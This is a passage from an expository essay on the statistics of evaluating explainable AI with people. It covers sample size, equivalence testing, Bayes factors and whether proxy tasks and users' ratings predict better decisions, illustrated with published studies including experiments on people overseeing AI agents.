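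A 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, cited in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) among others, is a better guide to how often new methods get tested. They surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five included an evaluation with users. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, thirteen did not give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts.

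None of these counts shows a trend, because the 2025 surveys pool studies from different years and the 2022 audit appears not to have been repeated. Some recent teams report power analyses, but there are too few examples to show how common this is, and several of these teams assume the same medium effect as before.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic quality scores with people's ratings, using 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. That is enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The paper argues that a score must track human ratings closely to replace them, and that a correlation below 0.3 would be of little use. This is a better justification than a default effect size because it ties the sample to the decision of whether to replace human ratings with the score. But it doesn't address correlations between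 0.3 and 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance only 50% to 60% of the time.

### Twelve people overseeing an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used a computer-use agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a long record of its steps. The researchers wanted to know how to present that record so that people notice mistakes.

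In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

Twelve people are enough for this purpose. If a problem affects one user in four, the chance that at least one of 12 people runs into it is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. For a problem that affects one in ten, it is 72%. But a sample of 12 is too small to show how common the problem is. If three of the 12 have it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users runs from about 5% to 57%.

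The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. When the agent's output was wrong, participants judged it correctly 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, and 39% of the time with a flowchart. But each format was tested on its own set of tasks, with only two wrong outputs per set, so the errors in the checklist set may have been easier to spot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used the result to choose a design to develop further, and it can support little more than that.

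The third study was a controlled experiment with 12 new participants. Each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with a new interface built around the checklist. Half the outputs were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
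| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made two more correct judgements with the new interface, both because they raised fewer false alarms. The standardised effect on accuracy is 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could make accuracy considerably worse or much better. People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces, but they had 24 chances to catch one with each, so the margin of error on that comparison is nearly 30 percentage points either way.

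The abstract also reports that the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors, but the interval for that effect (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

The most worrying result is that people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). This rests on 11 judgements per interface, which the analysis treats as independent even though they come from the same 12 people. Of the nine reported intervals, only this one excludes zero. With nine independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one interval would exclude zero about 37% of the time. Still, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy in their puzzle experiment, so the result is worth testing in a larger study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had low power, and they report intervals instead of p-values, which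 lets readers make these checks.

### Where the case for small studies stops

The first two of these studies show that a small sample can be enough to find a problem, suggest why it happens and help choose a design before anyone pays for a large trial. Peters and Carman accept small early studies for the same reason, and add that interviewing fewer people can give more insight into each person's experience.

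A shortage of experts is another good reason for a small sample. Rong and colleagues describe one study with five radiologists and another with 14 medical professionals, and cite a review of research on expertise in which most of the 73 sources had five to ten experts. The usual alternative is to test other people. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that only 12 of 41 papers had tested the domain experts their systems were meant for. A designer may well learn more about a radiology tool from five radiologists than from 500 crowd workers.

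An early design or a shortage of experts can justify running a small study. Neither justifies using that study to claim that one design beats another, or that two designs work equally well, because those claims need precise estimates.

These reasons also cover only a minority of the audited papers. Of the 220, 27 were qualitative, 11 described themselves as preliminary or exploratory, and 23 were aimed at professionals such as doctors or lawyers. Even with no overlap, that makes 61. (Another 67 mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, and the defence covers only the qualitative half of those.)

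By contrast, 152 studies were aimed only at lay users, who are easy to recruit online. *Explanation Navigator* paid participants $6.10 each for about 15 minutes. At that rate, before platform fees, it would cost about $4,800 to recruit the 786 people needed to detect an effect of 0.2, and about $24,000 to recruit the 3,880 needed for an effect of 0.09. Many teams don't have that money, and Peters and Carman would have counted a sentence saying so as a justification.

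## When does a null result show that explanations do not help?

Studies of the size described above will usually find no significant difference between people who see explanations and people who see only the AI's answer, even if explanations help a little. This null result can mean that any effect is too small to matter, or that the study was too small to show whether explanations helped or did harm. Papers often describe both cases as "no significant difference".

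The four studies in this table are invented. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a gain or loss of less than 2 points would be too small to matter.

| People per group | Observed effect (points) | p-value | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.0 | 0.48 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Settles nothing |
| 1,000 | +0.3 | 0.50 | −0.4 to 1.0 | Negligible effect |
| 1,000 | +1.0 | 0.025 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Real but negligible gain |
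| 100 | −2.5 | 0.08 | −4.8 to −0.2 | Possibly a harm that matters |

The top two studies have almost the same p-value, but only the one with 1,000 people per group shows that explanations make no useful difference. The bottom study is also non-significant, but its best estimate is a loss of more than 2 points. Reporting this result as "no effect" could hide a real harm, and only more data would show whether there is one.

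### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test checks whether the data are compatible with an effect of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they are compatible with an effect large enough to matter. In the usual method, called two one-sided tests, the researcher fixes a margin in advance, here 2 points either way, and tries to reject both a true effect of −2 or worse and a true effect of +2 or better.

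With 100 people per group, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. An observed gain of 1 point is 3 points above −2, or 2.1 standard errors, so the study can reject a meaningful harm (one-sided p = 0.02). But the gain is 1 point below +2, or 0.7 standard errors, so the study can't reject a meaningful benefit (p = 0.24). With 1,000 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.45 points, and a study with the same observed gain can reject both.

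Both tests are significant at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

An estimate can lie inside the equivalence margin and still be too imprecise to rule out a larger effect. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of two groups of 15 people whose mood ratings differ by 0.32 points, with a margin of 0.5. The 90% confidence interval extends to 0.99, beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group, the same difference is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the margin.

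Showing that an effect is negligible takes at least as many people as detecting one. If the true effect is exactly zero, 80% power requires:

n per group = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² / margin²

With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, an equivalence test needs about 430 people per group, compared with 393 to detect an effect of 0.2. If the true effect is 0.09, Haag's pooled estimate, the test needs about 1,020 per group because the effect is closer to the edge of the margin.

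Few published experiments on explanations set a margin, but readers can still calculate the smallest margin the data would support by adding 1.645 standard errors to the size of the estimate. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, gives this figure instead of a verdict. For the invented one-point gain, the smallest margin is 3.3 points with 100 people per group and 1.7 with 1,000. Readers can do the same calculation for the null result from three fraud analysts, or for null results in experiments on AI debate.

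### Where the margin comes from

*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial, describes several ways to choose the smallest effect of interest. For decisions at work, the natural starting point is the cost of errors. Suppose an analyst whose time costs $60 an hour takes 12 seconds to read an explanation, so each explanation costs 20 cents. If a wrong decision costs $10, explanations pay for themselves once they prevent two errors in every 100 decisions, so the smallest effect of interest is a 2-percentage-point drop in the error rate.

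If a wrong decision costs $100, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. With the same spread of scores, showing that explanations help by less than that would take about 43,000 people per group. An experiment of ordinary size therefore can't show that explanations are worthless when errors are very expensive.

The margin can differ for gains and harms. An organisation deciding whether to pay for explanations needs only a one-sided test of whether the gain is below 2 points. An organisation that already shows explanations, perhaps because the law requires it, may care more about ruling out harm.

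Researchers should fix the margin before seeing the data because the conclusion can depend on it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether how much job seekers value an explanation depends on how often the hiring AI makes mistakes. As the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, that value changed by 0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.011 to 0.030. The interval lies within the preregistered margin of 0.05 but extends slightly beyond a margin of 0.03, because its upper limit before rounding was 0.0304.

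### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the observed result was five times as probable if explanations do nothing as under the rival hypothesis. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can support the null. A factor near 1 means the data barely distinguish the two hypotheses. Lakens observes in the blog post *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that researchers often switch to Bayes factors to support a null without knowing that equivalence tests can also do this.

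The difficulty is that the analyst must specify how large the effect is likely to be under the rival hypothesis. The next table uses two versions of that hypothesis, one with likely effects of around 2 points (a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2) and one with likely effects of around 10 points. The observed gain is 1 point throughout.

| People per group | Rival expects about 2 points | Rival expects about 10 points |
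|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 in favour of no effect | 5.6 in favour of no effect |
| 1,000 | 2.4 in favour of an effect | 1.8 in favour of no effect |

The Bayes factor of 5.6 mostly shows that explanations don't change accuracy by 10 points, a change few people expected, even though it looks like respectable evidence that they do nothing. A Bayes factor for a null is therefore useful only if the rival hypothesis describes effects that someone believes in. It also tests whether the effect is exactly zero, but most organisations would rather know whether the effect is too small to be worth paying for.

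### Two misleading comparisons

A claim that two effects differ needs a test of the difference, which for effects in separate groups of people is the interaction test described earlier. Suppose that, with 100 people in each group, heatmaps raise accuracy by 3 points over the AI's answer alone (p = 0.03), and written rationales raise it by 1.5 points (p = 0.29). Only the heatmap effect is statistically significant, but the direct comparison between heatmaps and rationales is a difference of 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.29. The study has therefore not shown that heatmaps work better than rationales, or that rationales don't work.

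Power calculated from a study's observed effect adds nothing to the p-value, which already determines it, though some papers use it to defend a null result. A result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less. The one-point gain with 100 people per group has an observed power of 11%. The useful figure is the power to detect an effect large enough to matter, which is 29% for a gain of 2 points.

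### Nulls that come from the experiment itself

Even a narrow interval around zero can mislead. If people who see only the AI's answer already get 97% right, explanations can add at most 3 points, and scores will bunch together near the top. The interval will be narrow and the study may pass an equivalence test, but the result says little about harder work. (In some tasks no gain was possible for other reasons.)

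Inattentive participants dilute an effect. If a quarter of participants click through without reading, a true gain of 4 points among the rest becomes an average gain of 3, and detecting it takes nearly 80% more people. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the diluted effect but doesn't remove the dilution.

A manipulation can also be too weak, as when participants never open the explanation or can't follow it. Researchers can check for this by measuring something the explanation should change if participants use it, such as how well they predict the model's answers.

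Finally, opposite effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. Suppose people must decide whether a text contains a theme, and half the texts do. One group spots 80% of the themes but wrongly reports a theme in 40% of the other texts. Another group spots 60% and wrongly reports a theme in 20%. Both groups are right 70% of the time, but the first says "yes" to 60% of the texts and the second to 40%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used a task of this kind with 290 people in five conditions, including AI recommendations with and without explanations. Its main outcomes measure separately how well people tell the two kinds of text apart and how readily they say "yes".

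### Alufaisan and colleagues: a useful AI and an open question

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, had all the conditions needed to isolate the added effect of explanation. The team recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged from census records whether a person had a high income, and half judged from the COMPAS dataset whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Within each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's answer, and 50 saw the answer with a short if-then rule explaining it. Each person judged their own random draw of 50 cases, so the results don't depend on a handful of items.

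The paper plots its average scores but gives only one of them as a number. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the rest. The figures for AI alone come from the original paper.

| Condition | Income task (% correct) | Reoffending task (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 64.0 | 63.7 |
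| Person with the AI's answer | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Person with the AI's answer and an explanation | 73.0 | 60.0 |
| AI alone | 83.9 | 69.2 |

On the income task, the AI's answer raised accuracy significantly. The explanation added another 3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.28 after correction for multiple comparisons). The 95% interval for that gain runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the study can rule out larger harms or gains, but not that the explanation helped as much as the AI's answer did. The Bayes factor comparing no effect with effects of around 0.2 standard deviations is close to 1.

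The reoffending result is harder to interpret because the sources conflict. From the averages in the table, Schemmer and colleagues calculate a standardised effect of −0.55, with an interval from −0.95 to −0.15, which would be a significant harm. But Alufaisan and colleagues report p-values above 0.75 for every comparison on this task, when a gap of 3.9 points should have produced a p-value between 0.1 and 0.4, even after correction. The averages also imply an F statistic (a ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them) of about 3 for the overall test of the three conditions, but the paper reports 8.19.

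One published count points towards harm. Ten of the 50 people who saw only the AI's answer outscored the AI on their cases, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). The conflict can't be resolved without the raw data. Even if the paper's p-values are right, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of a small difference, so results from this task can't rule out a harm of that size.

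The abstract accurately reports "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact, but the discussion states that the missing effect was "not due to lack of statistical power". That is wrong for any effect likely to occur in practice, because groups of 50 could reliably detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points in this study. Even if the two groups had scored the same, the 90% interval would have extended 3.3 points either way, so no result could have shown that the effect was under 2 points.

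Inattention probably weakened the test further. A quarter of the people who saw the AI's answers left a question about their strategy blank or wrote nonsense, and these people scored close to chance. Explanations also didn't measurably lengthen response times. This may mean that people barely read the rules, but it is another null result from the same small groups.

### Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: large experiments on visible models

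*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added up weighted features. Some saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so participants who saw only the price had AI-only support, and the weights served as the explanation for the rest.

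In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing what it would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations, so the manipulation clearly worked. The researchers also expected them to follow the model more closely on ten ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. But in three experiments, they found no significant difference between this group and people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

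The middle column of the table gives that comparison, and a negative number means that people with the simple, visible model followed it more closely. The last column concerns an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced at about $1.5 million (the second experiment used prices a tenth as high). A positive number in this column means that people who saw the weights corrected the error less. All figures are standardised effects with 95% intervals, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

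| Experiment | Distance from the model on ordinary apartments | Failure to correct the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 (−0.12 to 0.23) | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.31) |
| 2 | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.28) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) |
| 3 | −0.09 (−0.28 to 0.11) | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) |
| 4, without a warning message | not tested | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.56) |

The version published in 2021 describes these findings as "highly-powered". The first experiment had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.25, but only about 17% power to detect an effect of 0.09. Its interval still rules out an improvement of more than 0.12 in following the model. The first two experiments had nearly the same design, and together they rule out an improvement of more than about 0.08. This is a much stronger null result than the one from Alufaisan and colleagues, although the intervals apply only to the ten apartments tested.

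But the comparison varied both the number of features and whether people could see the model's weights, and the appendix separates the two. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights deviated more from the model's predictions for ordinary apartments (p = 0.016), while people with fewer features seem to have deviated less, though not significantly, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the third experiment, people gave their own price before seeing the model. Those who could see the weights then moved further from their first guess towards the model's prediction (p = 0.001), the opposite of the effect in the first experiment. The preregistered hypotheses didn't cover these tests, so the results need replication. Still, the null result doesn't show that making a model visible has no influence on how closely people follow it.

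On the overpriced apartment, visible weights did harm in three of the four experiments. In the first, people who saw them named a price about $37,000 closer to the model's mistaken price, with an interval from $12,000 to $61,000. The third experiment found almost no difference and rules out a harm of more than about $29,000. One significant and one non-significant result don't show that the first and third experiments differ, and a direct comparison of their standardised effects gives p = 0.07. The third does differ clearly from the second (p = 0.002). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who commit to their own price first are more likely to notice an odd apartment.

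Their fourth experiment tested whether a message pointing out the unusual layout would help. Visible weights made people worse at correcting the model on both odd apartments when there was no message. Neither difference was significant with the message, and the researchers concluded that the effect disappears. The published statistics support this conclusion for one apartment, where the harm was significantly smaller with the message (p of about 0.01, if the standard errors were similar). For the other, a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the message may not have helped there. The team has put its data and code online, so anyone can run the exact test.

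The evidence of harm also comes from very few cases. The team tested error correction only on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. For a milder example with one bedroom and two bathrooms, visible weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price in any of the three experiments that included it. The harm is well established for the extreme cases tested, but not for other kinds of error.

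## Do proxy tasks and users' ratings predict better decisions?

In the first apartment-price experiment, people who saw the weights of a two-feature model were much better at predicting its answers, but seeing weights made people worse at correcting a large error. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had run only the prediction test, they could have reported a clear success. Many teams run only a prediction test or a questionnaire, and treat a good result as a sign that decisions will improve.

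### What each proxy leaves out

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, the prediction test introduced earlier, from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see the AI's answer to one case, with its explanation, and then predict its answer to an altered version of the case. For example, someone who reads that a model refused a loan because of the applicant's low income should expect it to approve the same applicant with a much higher income.

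Both tests are easy to run because researchers can score each prediction immediately against the AI's actual answer, without waiting years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and participants need no professional training. If the task is unfamiliar enough, people can score well only by learning something about the model.

The drawback of a prediction test is that it makes people attend to the AI and its explanation, because their whole task is to predict the AI's answer. A loan officer can accept or overrule that answer without reading the explanation. So the test measures what people can get from an explanation when they have to study it, but not whether they would study it at work. A correct prediction also scores the same whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

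Another common study design is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. This is quick and suits comparisons between explanation methods. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, object that such studies often don't say what the explanation is for. A developer looking for a bug may want every detail, while someone making decisions under time pressure may want one line.

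Ratings of trust, satisfaction or understanding take a minute to collect, and they matter in their own right, since people may abandon a tool they dislike. But they record impressions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, points out that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without relying on it appropriately. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, trust had a correlation of 0.43 with following the AI's advice, which is not the same as deciding well. (The paper also reports negative correlations within its explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.)

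### The food experiments

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared both kinds of proxy with real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the meal's nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix its accuracy at 75% and place its six errors at set points in the sequence.

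The AI's answers came with one of two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates the AI had identified as similar, and people had to work out what the plates had in common. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose an error. For example, one list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

In the proxy experiment, people saw the photograph, the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. The team recruited 200 people online and kept the 183 who passed simple attention checks. Everyone saw 12 meals with each kind of explanation.

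A separate experiment asked people to judge the fat content themselves, and kept 102 of 113 recruits. Of these, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. Those 65 again saw 12 meals with each kind of explanation. The table covers them and the 183 people in the proxy experiment.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredient list | Real decisions: similar plates | Real decisions: ingredient list |
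|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct overall | 64% | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

(The overall scores for real decisions are calculated from the published scores on right and wrong AI answers. In the proxy experiment, "correct" means matching the AI.)

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while people who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists. A direct comparison of the two experiments gives p-values of about 0.0005 for preference and 0.001 for trust. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

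People's preferences also poorly predicted which explanations helped them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, decision-makers got the answer right 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient lists, which they liked better (p = 0.01). The 95% interval for this 15-point difference is wide, from about 4 to 26 points, because each person saw only three AI errors with each kind of explanation. Overall accuracy was about the same with both, since people did slightly better with the lists when the AI was right.

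The evidence against prediction scores is weaker than the evidence against preferences. People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, and their overall decision accuracy didn't differ either. The only difference the prediction scores didn't reflect was in decision accuracy when the AI was wrong. This version of the prediction test also showed the true fat content, so someone who ignored every explanation and assumed the AI was right would have scored 75%, 11 points above the actual average. A prediction test without that shortcut might have been more informative.

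The decision experiment provides little evidence about how much explanations add to the AI's answer. People scored 68% with the answer alone and 74% with explanations, which the paper reports as a significant difference (p = 0.02). But the analysis treats about 2,000 decisions as independent, though they came from 84 people. If people's abilities had a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier planning example, the p-value would be about 0.07. The paper also doesn't report how the answer-only group did on the AI's errors, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation reduced over-reliance.

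Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. In the proxy experiment, people rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, and they may have preferred the similar plates because they had to study whichever explanation they were given. People making decisions could skip the lists, accept the AI's answer, and perhaps take the extra detail as a sign that the AI was competent. This is plausible, but neither experiment measured how closely people read the explanations. The experiments also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and in whether people saw the true fat content.

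In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, much like the people in the proxy experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. That fits their theory, but with only 11 people, the 95% interval for the share preferring the similar plates runs from 39% to 94%. These participants also accepted the AI's errors more often with the similar plates, which is the opposite of the online result.

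### How medicine tests a substitute outcome

The food experiments show that a proxy can rank explanations in the wrong order, but they compared only two kinds of explanation in one domain. One failure in one comparison is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. That range includes 10%, and a proxy with that failure rate would be very useful.

Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate outcome, and they have a standard way to test how far they can trust one. A cancer trial might measure tumour shrinkage because waiting for deaths would take a decade. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, describes two requirements. Patients who do well on the surrogate should also do well on the final outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the final outcome more.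 Testing the second requirement takes many trials, because each comparison of treatments supplies only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the final outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* therefore describes a single trial as insufficient.

A surrogate can meet the first requirement but fail the second. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery had later events, such as recurrence or death, at less than half the rate of the others. Yet differences between treatments in how often they cleared the tumour explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events (95% interval 0% to 25%). Across eight trials of a different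 surrogate, the time patients survive without the disease returning, treatment effects on the surrogate explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons for such failures, and two of them apply to explanations. The first is confounding: a careful participant will tend to predict the AI well and also make good decisions, whatever the explanation. The two scores then correlate across people even if explanations that improve prediction don't improve decisions. The second is that a treatment can affect the final outcome in ways the proxy doesn't capture. An explanation might teach people how the model works but also look so authoritative that they stop checking the model's answers.

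The same test for explanations would need dozens of randomised comparisons between AI-only support and some form of explanation. Each would measure the effect on both the proxy, such as prediction accuracy or rated trust, and real decisions. Researchers would then check whether explanations with larger effects on the proxy also had larger effects on decisions.

A dozen comparisons would not be enough to tell how well proxy tasks or users' ratings predict better decisions. Even if every effect were measured perfectly, a correlation of 0.7 from 12 comparisons would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 60 comparisons, the interval would be 0.54 to 0.81.

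Small studies would make the result even less clear. Suppose the true effects on each outcome vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each group has 100 people, giving each estimate a standard error of 0.14. A true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as about 0.47 unless the analysis corrected for the noise. If the same people supplied both measures, the measures would also share errors that could make the proxy look better than it is, and the analysis would have to remove those too.

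*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) tested late-stage diagnoses as a proxy for deaths. Across 57 trials, the correlation between screening's effects on the two was 0.69, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.84. Two earlier analyses, of 33 and 39 trials, had reached different conclusions about whether the proxy was good enough. The correlation was 0.91 for lung cancer but 0.58 for bowel cancer. In studies of AI explanations, a proxy might likewise work for heatmaps on medical scans but fail for written rationales about loans.

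A proxy's validation can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened once explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. After new follow-up treatments became available, the figure was 46% in a larger analysis. A proxy validated on older explanation methods would therefore need to be tested again on text written by a language model.

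*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses an AI model's prediction scores to approximate how useful explanations would be to people, citing a positive correlation between those scores and human evaluations of explanations. That correlation doesn't show that explanations with better prediction scores lead to better decisions.

### Can people tell what they have understood?

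Users' ratings of their understanding don't reliably show who can predict the AI, let alone who makes good decisions with it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Highlights marked roughly where to look, and their accuracy differed across four groups. People practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers on 20 more.

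Ratings such as "I understand how the AI works" had correlations of at most 0.24 with prediction accuracy, averaged over the groups. Predicting well did not prove understanding either. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned it without being able to put it into words.

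Ratings tracked prediction accuracy better when averaged by group. As the accuracy of the highlights fell from 100% to 70% and then 55%, prediction accuracy fell from 69% to 54% and then 53%, and the share of people who said they understood the AI fell from 59% to 40% and then 37%. Someone choosing between these highlights by their average ratings would have picked the ones that best helped people predict the AI, even though individual ratings were a poor guide to how well each person could predict it. This is the reverse of the breast cancer example. But it comes from a single experiment that didn't measure decisions, and more than a third of the people with the worst highlights said they understood an AI they could barely predict.

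### Matching papers to reviewers, with stand-ins

In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to help conference organisers assign papers to suitable reviewers. Busy academics are hard to recruit, so the team used a proxy task and proxy users. Crowdworkers read a summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it came from. Unlike a prediction test, the task requires a real decision with a right answer, though on simpler material.

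The preregistered study retained 271 participants, split into five groups. The team based the sample size on a pilot and a simulation. Everyone saw the AI's similarity score for each article, and four groups also saw highlighted text. On the 12 hard questions, choosing the highest-scoring article would have been right a third of the time, no better than guessing.

| Help in addition to the scores | Correct on hard questions |
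|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP, which highlights words that moved the AI's score | 35.2% |
| Automatic summary, which highlights three key sentences | 36.7% |
| Highlights of passages close in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

The last kind of highlighting also cut the average time on hard questions from 42 to 33 seconds. A fifth group, whose highlights marked passages with similar wording, also did significantly better than the group without highlights.

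The team's test compared people's average scores and did not account for highlights helping more on some questions than on others. Even if everyone saw the same 12 hard questions and the effect varied across those questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the loss with SHAP and the gain in the last row would remain significant (p below 0.04 after correction).

Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights helped, even in the two groups whose accuracy fell by about 10 points, so asking them would not have revealed the harm. This is stronger evidence against relying on ratings than the food experiments, because the study compared each kind of highlight with AI-only support and found large effects in both directions.

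The results may not carry over to assigning reviewers, because an organiser reads technical papers and long publication records, often knows the field, and may have several good candidates instead of one right answer. Two of the researchers, Chen and Talwalkar, call the experiment a proxy in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) and say they plan to test their highlighting in more realistic peer-review settings. They recommend using tests that need fewer resources to narrow down the candidate methods before a study with real users.

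### Confident programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the supplied checks and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

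In one silent defect, a billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how much progress people made with defects of this kind.

| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant | First round (of 36) | Second round (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
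| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes one defect in each round that someone fixed without a targeted check.)

People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. No group continued without feedback, so the improvement may come from the feedback or from practice.

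People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for these failures and 4.30 for successes. In the second, it was 3.94 and 4.22. With 28 successes and 43 failures, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so confidence may still carry a little information. But it would be of little use as a warning of failure, because most failures came with high ratings.

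Ratings of thoroughness were a better predictor of whether people fixed the defect. People rated their checking at 4.14 on average when they fixed it and 3.49 when they didn't (p = 0.023). Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the gap was 0.93 points. But people who usually gave themselves higher ratings did not tend to check more. A rating below someone's usual level may therefore indicate that they checked less carefully that time, but comparing ratings between two groups of different people could be misleading.

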